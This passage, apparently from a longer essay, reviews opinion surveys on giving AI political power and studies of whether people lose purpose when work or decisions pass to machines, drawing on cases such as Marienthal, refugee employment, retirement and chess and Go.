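
Pollsters have asked people directly whether they favour giving an AI political power. The share in favour has ranged from 4% in one international survey to about 75% among Chinese respondents in another. Much of this variation comes from how much power the AI would have and what people would give up, or get rid of, in exchange.

### Better decisions, but not on our behalf

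The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, runs the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys, each with about a thousand participants from around 70 countries. In three rounds between March and August 2025, it asked participants whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Slightly more people agreed each time, according to its report *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. The organisation's summary of the year, *How the World Lives with AI*, puts agreement at 37%.

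In Round 9 of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 36.6% of the 1,103 participants, who came from 69 countries, agreed that AI would decide better than politicians. But when asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled, only 3.7% chose an AI that would decide for them. Nearly half (49.7%) chose an AI that would help them understand the issues while they made the decision themselves. Even if everyone who wanted an AI to decide also rated it above politicians, about nine in ten of those who rated it that way wanted something else.

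They might still accept living under an AI's decisions. The 3.7% measures first choices, and people can accept arrangements they rank much lower. For example, only 8.4% chose a human who would decide on their behalf, yet that is roughly how representative government works, and most people put up with it.

Another pair of questions is more revealing because participants had to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% thought AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% thought it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that humans should decide because they are affected and the AI is not. That reason doesn't depend on ability, so it would still apply however capable the AI became. Still, about a third of participants did not rule out an AI that made the rules.

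People were also less willing to use AI the more independently it acted for them. About 31% were comfortable with an AI that wrote their arguments and 27% with one that represented those arguments, but fewer than 10% would send one to a meeting in their place. While 38% would use AI to look for common ground whenever it might be useful, only 13.5% would base new rules on the common ground it found. Convenience made a difference, though. When the alternative was a long meeting in person, a third preferred an AI that quickly applied the existing rules.

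The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% were under 35. Younger people are usually keener on AI in politics, so a sample more typical of the world's population might have been even less willing to let an AI decide.

### A quarter of Europeans, then half

The most widely reported figures come from IE University in Spain. In January 2019 it polled 2,500 adults in western Europe (World Economic Forum, *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, 2019). One in four preferred AI to politicians for important decisions about running their country, rising to one in three in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom (IE University, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, 2019). In the same poll, 70% wanted politicians to take strong measures to limit automation. The 25% and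 the 70% could be entirely separate groups of people, so the results are not necessarily a paradox, as the university called them.

Two years later, a survey that asked a different question found about twice as much support. IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reported that 51% of Europeans were in favour of giving parliamentary seats to algorithms. According to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021), the researchers asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data.

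An AI that held some of the seats would share decisions with the human members, who could outvote it if they had a majority, so this is a much smaller transfer of power than the headline suggests. König (2022) pointed out in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* that the question also combines two proposals, reducing the number of politicians and giving seats to an AI. People may have agreed because they wanted fewer politicians and didn't much mind who or what got the seats.

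The British results also suggest that enthusiasm has not surged. One in three Britons favoured AI in 2019 and 31% did in 2021, with 69% against. Among the European countries surveyed in 2021, Spain had the highest support, at about 65%.

In the 2021 poll, a third of Europeans preferred an algorithm to a civil servant for deciding their welfare payments or a work visa. A later IE University survey found that large majorities were comfortable with more modest uses, such as helping people look for jobs (79%) and managing city traffic (77%). Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational “AI divide”* also notes that 34% of young Europeans would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf. This would be an odd kind of delegation, because the voter would keep her legal right to vote and could delete the app, while the AI decided which party got her support.

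### From advice to the final say

König tested more systematically how an AI's power affects support for it. He asked 1,115 Germans aged 18 to 74 to rate six uses of AI on a five-point scale, bearing in mind that the technology would probably become more advanced. The uses were routine administration, complex administration, informing decisions in places such as ministries, assisting members of parliament, making decisions in place of politicians, and standing for election. Average support fell as the AI's authority grew, and only routine administration scored above the middle of the scale. Support for the last two uses was very low, though about one respondent in ten gave them a score of three or more.

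*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey that asked people in the United Kingdom and Japan how much they supported two uses of AI. In one, AI would help members of parliament make better decisions, and in the other, "AI or robots" would make the decisions instead of politicians. Answers ranged from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support).

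| | Average support in the UK (990 people) | Average support in Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps members of parliament | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots decide for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible score to the idea of AI making decisions rather than just advising. Japanese respondents were cautious too, but they minded the step from advice to decisions much less, with an average score only about a quarter of a point lower for decisions. The mention of robots may have put some people off, because it suggests a physical machine rather than software. The averages also leave out people who answered "don't know" or skipped a question that the analysis needed. In Britain this removed a quarter of the original sample, and many of those people may not have made up their minds.

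Even AI advice to politicians was unpopular in Britain, where almost half of respondents gave it the lowest score. Half the participants in the Global Dialogues chose AI assistance, but that AI would have helped the participants themselves. People who distrust their member of parliament have little reason to want AI to help her do her job.

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three British studies of how much weight people think AI should have when several parties share a decision. People gave it considerably less than they gave politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to advise these groups rather than decide alone, and thought it more suitable for decisions that were not ideologically charged.

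Haesevoets and colleagues also used three sources of legitimacy that political scientists often distinguish. Input legitimacy comes from citizens having a say, throughput legitimacy from a fair and open procedure, and output legitimacy from good results. Participants thought AI added less legitimacy than people did, and mostly through its results. They saw human experts the same way. This is a problem for the idea that a machine's competence will win it acceptance, because better results would improve the kind of legitimacy where AI is already strongest without giving citizens a say.

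### An AI that chooses where the wind turbines go

Attitudes can differ when people judge a particular decision. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, gave 1,205 Germans a short description of how a region might choose sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI proposed the sites using technical and geographical data and information about local people, including their acceptance of turbines. In the other, a citizens' council proposed them. Officials had to approve the sites in both versions.

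Participants then rated the process on a five-point scale. They rated the influence of people like them about 0.23 of a point lower when the AI made the proposals. But the researchers found no significant difference in whether participants thought the process was fair and appropriate, whether they thought it would achieve its goals, or whether they accepted the decision. The estimated gap in fairness ratings was close to zero, and the true gap was unlikely to be much more than a tenth of a point.

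The AI did well here, given that the human version was more democratic than usual. Most planning decisions in Germany don't involve a citizens' council. Lünich and colleagues suggest that the difference in influence might have been smaller if they had compared the AI with ordinary planning officials. They contrast their results with a German survey in which only about 15% of people favoured using AI in political decisions. Perhaps people who dislike the general idea of AI in politics find it harder to object to an AI's map of suitable hillsides when an official has to sign it.

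The researchers also tested whether a threat would make people more willing to rely on AI. They ran the survey in July and August 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Germans were worried about their gas supply. Some participants read a quotation in which the economics minister, Robert Habeck, described energy as a weapon. Reading it had no significant effect on how they rated either process. Conflict can increase support for dominant human leaders, but this experiment showed no sign of the same effect for an AI adviser. However, many participants were probably worried about energy already, so the quotation may not have worried them much more.

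The wind-power experiment did not include an AI that decided alone, but an earlier one by Starke and Lünich (2020) did. It asked 572 participants about decisions in the European Union, and they preferred combining AI with human decision-makers to leaving everything to the AI. As in the wind-power experiment, the combined arrangement did as well as humans alone on fairness and results. König concluded from the study that people may find an AI unacceptable even if it delivers better outcomes. The experiments so far suggest that people object much more to removing humans from a decision than to involving AI in it.

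### Who is more willing

Men and younger people tend to be more open to AI in politics. Pickering and colleagues found this in both countries for AI that replaces politicians, although in Britain the gender difference disappeared once they allowed for general attitudes to AI. The Korean website Mobiinside reported that in the 2021 IE University survey, more than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 favoured giving seats to an AI, while most of those over 55 did not. British graduates were more favourable than non-graduates to AI that helps members of parliament, but less favourable to AI that replaces them.

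In König's German survey, optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of support for using it in administration or to assist politicians. For AI that would replace politicians, optimism mattered less than half as much, and people's ideas about democracy began to matter. Those who thought democracy should involve competing views and constant argument were less supportive. So were populists, who thought politics should carry out the single true will of the people. Support was higher among people who thought politicians should simply get on with governing, and among those who didn't care which views prevailed as long as politics delivered what people wanted.

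People who wanted experts to make political decisions were no more likely than others to support AI decision-makers, which is surprising because they ought to be the natural supporters of an AI technocracy. The result is also a problem for the hierarchy-and-status argument, since these people would willingly defer to those who know more. Perhaps in 2022 they didn't think an AI knew more, or perhaps their respect for experts depends on things a machine lacks, such as a career and a reputation to lose.

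### Disorder, dominance and the Spanish studies

In *Enter the matrix*, the psychologists Dono and Moreno Bella (2024) ran three studies, with 754 people in Spain in total, to find out what sort of person would support an AI technocracy. They thought anomie, the feeling that society and its leadership are falling apart, might lead people to support one. They also expected anomie to affect people differently if they strongly disliked uncertainty or were high in social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups dominate others.

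People who felt more anomie supported AI technocracy more. But when researchers tried to change how much anomie participants felt in two experiments, support did not change. An exploratory analysis found a small effect for one part of anomie, the sense that leadership has broken down. So anomie may not cause the support. People who are gloomy about society might, for example, be more willing to agree with any radical proposal.

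Neither the dislike of uncertainty nor the taste for group dominance significantly changed the link between anomie and support for AI rule. This result doesn't support the view that a love of hierarchy leads people to accept machine rule, but the test was indirect. It examined whether a taste for dominance strengthens the effect of anomie, not whether people with that taste like AI rule more in general. Liking a ranking of human groups is also different from wanting a machine above everyone. Participants in Xu and colleagues' experiments wanted a firmer hierarchy among people when they felt threatened by robots.

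A larger Spanish survey could help, but it measured people's taste for group dominance poorly. Moreno-Bella, Dono and Moya (2025), in *Supporting the technocracy of artificial intelligence*, reported how 1,541 people responded to statements such as one that parliament would work better if AI made the important decisions. They used only four questions to measure the taste for dominance, and the answers were not very consistent with each other. The scale's reliability was 0.55, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. A weak link between dominance and support in these data might therefore only reflect poor measurement.

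### Left and right change places

Conservatives were consistently more supportive of AI technocracy in the Spanish studies. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi, 2024) found the opposite in Israel. The study surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023, during mass protests against a right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. Support for AI in government decisions averaged 3.14 on a six-point scale among people on the left and in the centre, and 2.85 among people on the right. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so the left and centre were only less opposed than the right.

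One explanation is that people welcome AI when their opponents are in power. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Israeli left and centre rated their warmth towards the government at 12 and towards AI at 58. Within that group, people who felt less able to influence politics were more supportive of AI. Spain has had a Socialist prime minister since 2018, so conservatives there had reason to want a change. In Britain, people on the right were more supportive of AI in November 2024, four months after Labour won a general election.

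The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Conservatives have governed Japan for most of the period since 1955, and Pickering and colleagues found no significant link there between ideology and support for AI. Japanese people who trusted the government more were also more willing to let AI advise politicians or replace them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if support for AI were a protest against the government. In Germany, König found little sign that political discontent explained support for AI, although people who were less satisfied with how democracy worked were a little more willing to see AI replace politicians. The surveys also asked about different things. The Israeli questions were largely about AI as an aid to government, and the Spanish ones were about AI that makes the important decisions.

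Support for AI decision-makers may also vary between countries because people compare AI with the officials they have. Gur and colleagues cite research by Castelo (2023) in which people from countries with more corruption were readier to have AI make decisions. A shopkeeper who has to bribe an inspector may prefer a mediocre algorithm that can't take bribes. Mobiinside reports that about 75% of Chinese respondents to the 2021 IE University survey supported giving parliamentary seats to an AI, while 60% of Americans were opposed. Chinese citizens don't directly elect their national legislature, so they would lose less if an algorithm took some of its seats. High support for AI where democracy is weak may therefore have more to do with the legislature than with AI.

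### A poll of young American voters

Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the results seemed to show that a large minority of young Americans would accept something close to AI technocracy. According to *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025), 41% supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control of most public policy, while 49% were opposed. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll. Donald Kendal, who directs the institute's Emerging Issues Center, called the results "stunning" and saw in them an "AI strong man mentality" among young people who had lost faith in institutions.

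The wording probably raised the figure. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) shows that before answering the policy question, people read that many Americans were unhappy with the effectiveness of government officials, agencies and politicians, but nothing about what could go wrong with an AI. A similar question was about putting an AI in charge of the world's biggest armed forces to reduce deaths in war. Although that purpose is hard to object to, 56% opposed the idea and 35% supported it.

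A third question asked about giving an AI authority to determine people's rights, including free speech and religion, and 36% were in favour. So support fell only from 41% to about 35% as the proposals went from ordinary policy to basic rights and armies. König's German respondents, by contrast, became much less supportive as the AI gained authority. The young Americans may have been expressing a mood more than weighing each proposal. An independent survey in the same week also found evidence of that mood. The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) covered 2,040 Americans aged 18 to 29, and its director described their trust in democracy, the economy and each other as "fraying".

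The poll also casts doubt on the idea that people support AI when their opponents are in power. Support was 55% among young conservatives when a Republican was president and his party controlled Congress, according to The Christian Post's *Survey*. Support was higher among men (46%) than women (37%).

Side by side, the surveys of AI that would hold real political power look like this:

| Who answered | What the AI would do | Result |
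|---|---|---|
| Europeans, 2019 | Make important decisions about running the country | 25% prefer it to politicians |
| Europeans, 2021 | Take some seats in a smaller parliament | 51% in favour |
| Britons, 2024 | Take decisions for politicians | Nearly 80% give the lowest score |
| American voters under 40, 2025 | Control most public policy | 41% in favour |
| Internet users in 69 countries, Round 9 | Decide community matters for people | 3.7% choose it from several options |

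GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they ask and when. The highest figures in the table come from questions that mention something people already dislike, either the number of politicians or their performance, and the lowest comes from the only question that gave people the option of deciding for themselves.

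### Trust, competence and consent

Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58% of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. Participants answered separate questions about the two and did not have to choose between them. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project reported that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, which isn't quite what participants had said.

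Trusting a chatbot is easier than trusting a politician. People choose their chatbot and can close the window when they don't like its answer, whereas a politician may be someone they voted against and can raise their taxes. Someone who trusts a chatbot more than a politician therefore may not want to be governed by AI, just as a mother who trusts her babysitter more than the education minister may not want the babysitter to run the schools.

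The trust also doesn't extend to the companies that make the chatbots. About 35% of people trusted AI companies and 37% distrusted them, while only 15.5% distrusted chatbots, according to Agnew, the project's research director. People who get help with a cover letter from a chatbot may see no connection to its maker's ambitions. If the same system set pensions, they would have good reason to think about who could change its instructions, and they might lose much of their trust in it.

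The 37% who thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives were comparing it with people most participants didn't trust. Someone could agree because she thinks highly of AI or because she thinks little of her government. Only the first reason resembles the admiration that the hierarchy-and-status argument requires.

Consent means agreeing to be bound by the machine's decisions, including those you think are wrong. A man can trust his chatbot's advice on his mortgage and believe it would write a better housing policy than the minister, but still insist that people should vote on the policy. These views are consistent, because voting may matter to him for reasons other than the quality of the result. Conversely, a shopkeeper who pays bribes to an inspector might consent to an algorithm he neither trusts nor admires, because he is sure the inspector is worse.

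The usefulness objection gets some support from what people in Round 9 wanted instead of an AI ruler. About 77% thought that a personal report from an AI, explaining how a community decision would affect their household, would make them more likely to take part in it, though saying so in a poll is much easier than taking part. Nearly half said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything. They may have good reason to think so, and people elsewhere share the impression. In a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only 39% of people thought that taking part in a public consultation influences what the government does. This is close to Mill's view that people stop thinking about public affairs when their conclusions have no effect, though here the governments are human.

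### Answers about machines that don't exist yet

Most people who answer these surveys have probably never seen a machine that could run a country well, so they have to imagine one, and many will picture a chatbot that has made simple mistakes. Several researchers tried to allow for this. König asked people to bear future progress in mind, Pickering and colleagues asked them to think about the next few years, and the Rasmussen questions began with the condition that AI continues to improve. The results still ranged from overwhelming rejection in Britain to 41% support among young Americans, so reminding people that AI will get better doesn't seem to move opinion strongly in one direction.

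Real improvements in AI haven't had an obvious effect either. About 37% of respondents to the Global Dialogues in 2025 agreed that AI could decide better than representatives, and 36.6% agreed in Round 9, even though AI systems had become much more capable in the meantime. If people judged a machine's political judgement by its general ability, that figure should have risen. Perhaps they hadn't noticed the improvement, or didn't think skill in mathematics and programming was very relevant to governing. The gap between AI and politicians may also have to become far wider, or more visible in politics, before opinions change.

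People can be wrong about how they will feel about something once they have lived with it. Before a trial began in 2006, most people in Stockholm opposed a charge for driving into the city. After several months of lighter traffic, a majority voted to keep it. An AI that ran one city's housing well for ten years might change minds in the same way, and no survey taken beforehand could measure that change. But the people of Stockholm knew they could vote to end the charge, and people governed by an AI with the final say might not have that option.

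Survey answers can also overstate how willing people are, because agreeing with a pollster has no consequences. The candidate in Cheyenne who promised to obey a chatbot won 3% of the vote, far below 41%, although the chatbot was weak.

The most consistent survey finding is that people prefer an AI that advises to one that decides. In practice, it may be hard to keep an AI that advises from effectively making the decisions. Gur and colleagues describe a Polish system that recommended how to allocate resources for getting people into work. Clerks were supposed to review its recommendations, but they questioned fewer than 1 in 100.

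## Do people lose purpose when something else does it better?

The Polish clerks who approved nearly everything their software recommended kept their jobs, their salaries and the power to disagree. According to the usefulness objection, they still lost something important, because the outcome hardly depended on them any more. Whether people in that position feel useless is a factual question, but no country has an AI government in which to study it. The best evidence comes from people who lost their work or no longer needed it, and from people who kept doing something after a machine became better at it.

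### A village without work

In 1929 the textile factory that supported Marienthal, a village about twenty miles from Vienna, closed. When researchers arrived more than two years later, three-quarters of the families were living on unemployment payments. In *Marienthal*, first published in German in 1933, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel described how little the villagers did with their free time. One man who filled in a time sheet wrote only "in the meantime midday comes around" for the end of his morning. He also recorded an hour for walking home from a park about 300 yards away.

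Jahoda and colleagues called the residents' leisure a "tragic gift". They watched the main street from a hidden window and counted how often passers-by stopped. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, but only one woman in six did, because the women still had households to run. Borrowing from the workers' library fell by 49% in two years, even though the library had dropped its fee and added more books.

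The villagers' response counts against the refusal version of the usefulness objection. Christian Fleck notes in his introduction to the book that many political activists and social scientists of the time expected the unemployed to rebel, but the people of Marienthal became resigned. Mill expected much the same passivity under a good despot. He also thought that passive people would envy their neighbours, and there are signs of that in Marienthal too. Villagers sent the authorities 9 denunciations accusing people of working while drawing benefits in 1928–29, and 28 in 1930–31. Of the later ones, 21 turned out to be unfounded.

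But poverty could explain a lot of this. The average family lived on about a quarter of a normal wage. A seven-year-old boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes, and people whose dogs disappeared no longer bothered to report it. The poorest families were also the most likely to be apathetic or in despair. An AI government might make everyone rich, so the usefulness objection depends on how much of the villagers' misery would have remained if somebody had kept paying their wages.

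### What a job gives besides pay

Jahoda spent much of her later career on this question. She argued that a job provides five unintended benefits: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a collective purpose, status, and a reason to be active. She used "collective purpose" to mean the feeling of being useful to others, which is the subject of the usefulness objection. Paul, Scholl and colleagues combined 106 studies of her theory in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (2023).

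| What a job provides | Gap between employed and unemployed people | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Status | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.03 |

The gaps are in standard deviations, so a gap of 0.45 means the average employed person feels more useful to others than about two-thirds of unemployed people do. The last column shows how strongly each item predicts mental health when the other five are held constant, on a scale where 0 means no link. Feeling useful is the second-strongest predictor, a little behind money. Together, the six items account for only 19% of the differences in people's mental health.

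These figures come mainly from comparing different people, and someone who is already depressed may be more likely to lose a job. Homemakers also fit the theory badly. They have no employer, but they did not differ significantly from employed people on any of the five benefits. Paul and colleagues suggest that many of them are on parental leave and still think of themselves as having an occupation. A simpler explanation is that parents caring for small children know they are needed.

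### Paid to work, or just paid

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, used an experiment to separate the effects of work from those of money. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal employment. One group got a part-time job for two months. About three days a week, they walked round their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing. Another group received the same amount of money just for answering a weekly survey, and a control group received a small fee for the survey.

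The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures into one index of wellbeing. The job raised the index by 0.21 of a standardised unit compared with the control group, while the money alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been chance. The job also reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations. For comparison, at the start of the study, refugees who had lost a loved one in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not.

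The refugees seemed to know that the work was good for them. After eight weeks, about two-thirds were willing to work another week for no pay. Most of those would choose the unpaid work over an easier activity that paid about $2.50, which was as much as the average participant had in savings. Some may have hoped that the job would lead to another, but giving workers a certificate to show future employers made no measurable difference to their well-being.

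This is the best evidence that work is good for people apart from the money, and it supports the harm version of the usefulness objection. However, the job seems to have helped because workers felt more valuable to their families, which has little to do with government. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that serving the community or meeting people made a difference. In a 2021 version of the paper, they reported that the benefits were concentrated among men, which would make sense if men in a conservative community felt a particular duty to provide. A father who feels valuable because he brings home wages would not lose that feeling if an AI ran the government.

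The experiment also bears on Yudkowsky's complaint that humans in Banks's Culture would have only "cute little roles". The refugees' job existed because economists wanted to study the effects of having one, and it still helped the refugees. But they may well have believed that somebody needed their counts. The job might have felt very different if a drone had been making the same counts more accurately.

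The refugees had very little else to do. On a typical day they spent eight waking hours on napping, sitting idle and similar "leisure", and 78% of them showed signs of depression before the study began. To see whether work has similar benefits in a rich country, two economists went back to Marienthal. From 2020 the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to everyone in the municipality who had been out of work for about a year. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired the first 62 participants by age, education and similar characteristics, and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier.

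Two months after the early group started work, its members scored 0.108 higher than the others on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures the benefits in Jahoda's theory. But that scale includes money, and the early starters were earning about €390 a month more. Relief from financial strain improved the most, by 0.199. The feeling of collective purpose rose by only 0.063, and with 43 people answering the survey, that could easily be chance. The job guarantee clearly helped the participants, but it is much weaker evidence than the refugee experiment on whether people need to feel useful.

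### People who no longer need to work

Retirement is a useful test of whether purpose depends on work, since many retirees stop being useful to an employer overnight. Surveys find that retired people feel less purposeful. *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?* (Best and Hill, 2020), a study of 558 people in Hawaii, found that those who had fully retired reported less sense of purpose than those still working. People who had partly retired felt as purposeful as full-time workers, which suggests that a little work may be enough to sustain a sense of purpose.

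Such comparisons can mislead because people often retire after something has already gone wrong, such as an illness or the death of a husband or wife. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by measuring how people's sense of purpose changed when pension rules, rather than events in their own lives, led them to stop working. Americans can first claim a state pension at 62 and can claim the full amount at an age between 65 and 67, depending on when they were born. Many people retire when they reach one of these ages, whether or not anything has gone wrong in their lives.

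Among the 8,113 Americans the study followed for up to eight years, retirement caused a sizeable rise in sense of purpose. The gain came mostly from poorer people who left jobs they disliked. One survey question was whether their daily activities often seemed trivial and unimportant, and apparently many jobs seem more so than retirement does. A warehouse worker who spends her first free year looking after her grandchildren has probably become more useful by her own standards. We can't learn much from this method about people who would have kept working whatever the pension rules were, and the road planner who loves his job may be one of them.

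Retired people may also replace work with other activities. Lewis and Hill found in *Does being active mean being purposeful in older adulthood?* that older Americans reported a stronger sense of purpose at times when they did more leisure activities, though people who feel purposeful may be more inclined to go out. Others don't seem to miss having a purpose. Best, Pfund and colleagues (2021) note in *Older Adults Place Greater Importance on a Purposeful Retirement* that some people consider one unnecessary once they have retired.

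Luck frees lottery winners from financial necessity, often while they are still young. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared people who had won different amounts. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, a small effect that showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been zero. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, the mental health measure included questions about feeling important and being able to solve everyday problems. If wealth made people feel useless, larger wins should have made these answers worse.

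The evidence from Swedish lottery winners gives little support to Bostrom's fear that people would turn into contented blobs if they didn't need to earn a living. But most of the winners could not have lived on their prizes for the rest of their lives, and a separate study of Swedish lotteries by Cesarini and colleagues found that winners cut back their work only modestly. More importantly, a hospital still needs a nurse's work after she wins the lottery, even if she no longer needs the wages. If a machine did everything better, her work would no longer be needed, even if she still wanted to do it.

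### Chess and Go after the machines won

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. A free program on a phone can now beat any human. Yet more people seem to play chess than ever, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022. This growth shows that strong computers don't drive people away from the game, but not that they attract people to it, since many members joined because of the pandemic or *The Queen's Gambit*, a television series about a chess prodigy. Hardly anyone watches the tournaments in which programs play each other, although the chess is much better than in human tournaments.

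Human play has also improved. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players since 1950. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made markedly better decisions and tried more moves that nobody had played before. The study used an AI to judge each move, so players who copied an AI would naturally score well, though people also learned Go from each other by copying good moves.

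Lee Sedol took it much harder. He retired in 2019, at 36, explaining that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the Korean Go association, so the machines may not have been his only reason. We would expect his reaction if machines mainly hurt the few people who had a chance of being the best at something.

Chess survives because tournament rules ban computers and because nothing outside the game depends on finding the best move, so its survival does not show that people would be just as happy to go on governing after machines had become better at it. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move, has no such ban, and the international federation allows players to consult any program. At the highest level nearly every game is now a draw, because both players have access to almost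 perfect advice, and it is hard to see how much the humans add.

Government would probably resemble correspondence chess more than a tournament. Nobody would forbid a health minister to consult the best available adviser during an epidemic just so she could have the satisfaction of deciding what to do by herself. If she consulted it and nearly always followed its advice, she would be in the same position as the Polish clerks.

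### When one mathematician emptied a field

Mathematics lies between chess and government, since people do it partly for pleasure and partly for the results. In one case from before AI, the superior performer was a human. William Thurston's *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) describes how he rapidly proved a series of theorems in the 1970s about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians began to leave the subject and advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out".

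Thurston thought he had left interesting problems unsolved. He blamed himself for assuming that his colleagues wanted answers. "More than the knowledge, people want personal understanding," he wrote, and they also wanted credit for theorems of their own. His papers had given them little of either. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining his way of thinking and building a community of people who could use it. That field flourished, and others proved many of its important results.

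Now that AI has settled several famous open problems, all of mathematics could face what happened to foliations. Thurston's experience suggests that a superior mind may drive people out of a field by announcing answers, but may draw them in by teaching. Teaching worked for Thurston partly because he was one man with limited time, which left theorems for other people to prove. An AI could explain its ideas to every graduate student in the world and still prove the next theorem before them, so they would understand the mathematics but might not get credit for it.

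The same difference matters in politics. A machine could publish the right water policy for a valley, or it could spend a year helping the farmers understand how the river works. The farmers would probably feel less redundant after the year of teaching, even if the policy were the same.

### Working with AI and beside robots

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with more than 3,500 people to study how a machine's help with an ordinary task affects motivation (*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*). Participants did a task such as brainstorming or writing a performance review, either alone or with a chatbot, and then did a different task alone.

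People produced better work with the chatbot, but the improvement disappeared when they worked without it. On the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout felt much the same as before. This suggests that part of the harm comes from the contrast with easier, aided work. If the same holds for government, citizens who took power back from an AI might find running their own affairs tedious.

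On the other hand, participants felt more in control when they went back to working alone. So people can value their control over a task and be bored by it at the same time. The experiments also lasted only minutes, and brief boredom is very different from losing purpose in life.

Machines can affect people at work without helping them. In *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors*, Yam, Tang and colleagues compared 185 American metropolitan areas and found that people in areas with more industrial robots searched more for recruitment websites. Such searches are a rough measure of fear, because people also look for a new job when they want a better one. So the researchers also ran an experiment in Singapore, where people felt less secure in their jobs after being led to think about robots at work. In India, the researchers followed engineers who dealt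 with robots every day. Those who felt less secure because of the robots reported more burnout and were ruder to their colleagues.

This complicates the finding by Granulo and colleagues that people would rather lose their job to a robot than to another person. Even if being replaced by a robot is less humiliating, waiting to see whether it will happen is unpleasant. But fear of losing a job is partly fear of losing the pay. Yam and colleagues also found that robots caused less insecurity when people had first reflected on what they valued most, such as friends, family or religion. That fits the finding about refugees in Bangladesh, who felt better mainly because they mattered more at home.

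People may also protect their pride by changing their minds about what makes humans special. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Weifeng Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 920 people in China. They focused on agency, defined as the capacity for thought and action. In one experiment, each of 240 people read that robots had reached a remarkable level of agency, read that robots still had very little, or read nothing. They then rated seven abilities, including planning, thought and communication, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

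| What people read | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Robots have a lot of agency | 4.65 |
| Nothing | 5.01 |
| Robots have little agency | 5.20 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. In another experiment, people who read about highly capable robots were also much more likely to feel that the line between humans and machines was blurring, which partly explained the lower ratings. Xu and colleagues suggest that people want humans to remain distinctive, so if robots can plan, people decide that planning was never what made humans special.

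The wording of the question weakens that conclusion. A person who has just read that robots are brilliant planners may think planning has become more essential to robots without thinking it any less essential to humans, and the scale can't distinguish that from thinking it less essential to humans. Even the people who read about capable robots stayed on the human side of the midpoint. But if the interpretation is right, it is a problem for the refusal version, because people who come to care less about deciding things as machines get better at it will be less inclined to fight for the right to decide. Mill and Bostrom would disagree about whether that would be a healthy adjustment or part of the damage.

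### How much does political power matter to people?

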